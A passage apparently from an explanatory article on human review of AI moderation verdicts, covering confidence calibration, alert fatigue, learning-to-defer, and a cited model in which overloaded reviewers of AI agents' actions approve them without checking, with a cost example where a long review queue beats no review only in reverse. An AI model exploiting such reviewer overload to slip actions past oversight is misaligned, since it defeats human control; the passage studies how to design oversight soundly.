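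When higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. The SafeConf models' stated confidence works as a probability of safety, so a moderator could face a similar pattern on their "unsafe" verdicts.

### Too many cases for review

Security teams have a similar problem with automated alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on filtering and ranking alerts so that analysts can cope. In moderation, a long queue also delays decisions. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) proposes an algorithm that weighs this delay against the loss from leaving a post unreviewed, because the number of posts and the reviewers' capacity change over time.

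*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers of AI agents' actions who become more likely to approve without checking as cases pile up. In this model, sending more cases to people can make the system less safe. The study used scored data and did not observe real reviewers, but the earlier example shows how more review could make results worse. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 2% of texts when they check only the 100 low-confidence verdicts, and on 12% when they check all 300 low- and medium-confidence ones. The total cost is then 535 with the short queue, 625 with no reviewers, and 655 with the long queue, so the long queue is worse than no review.
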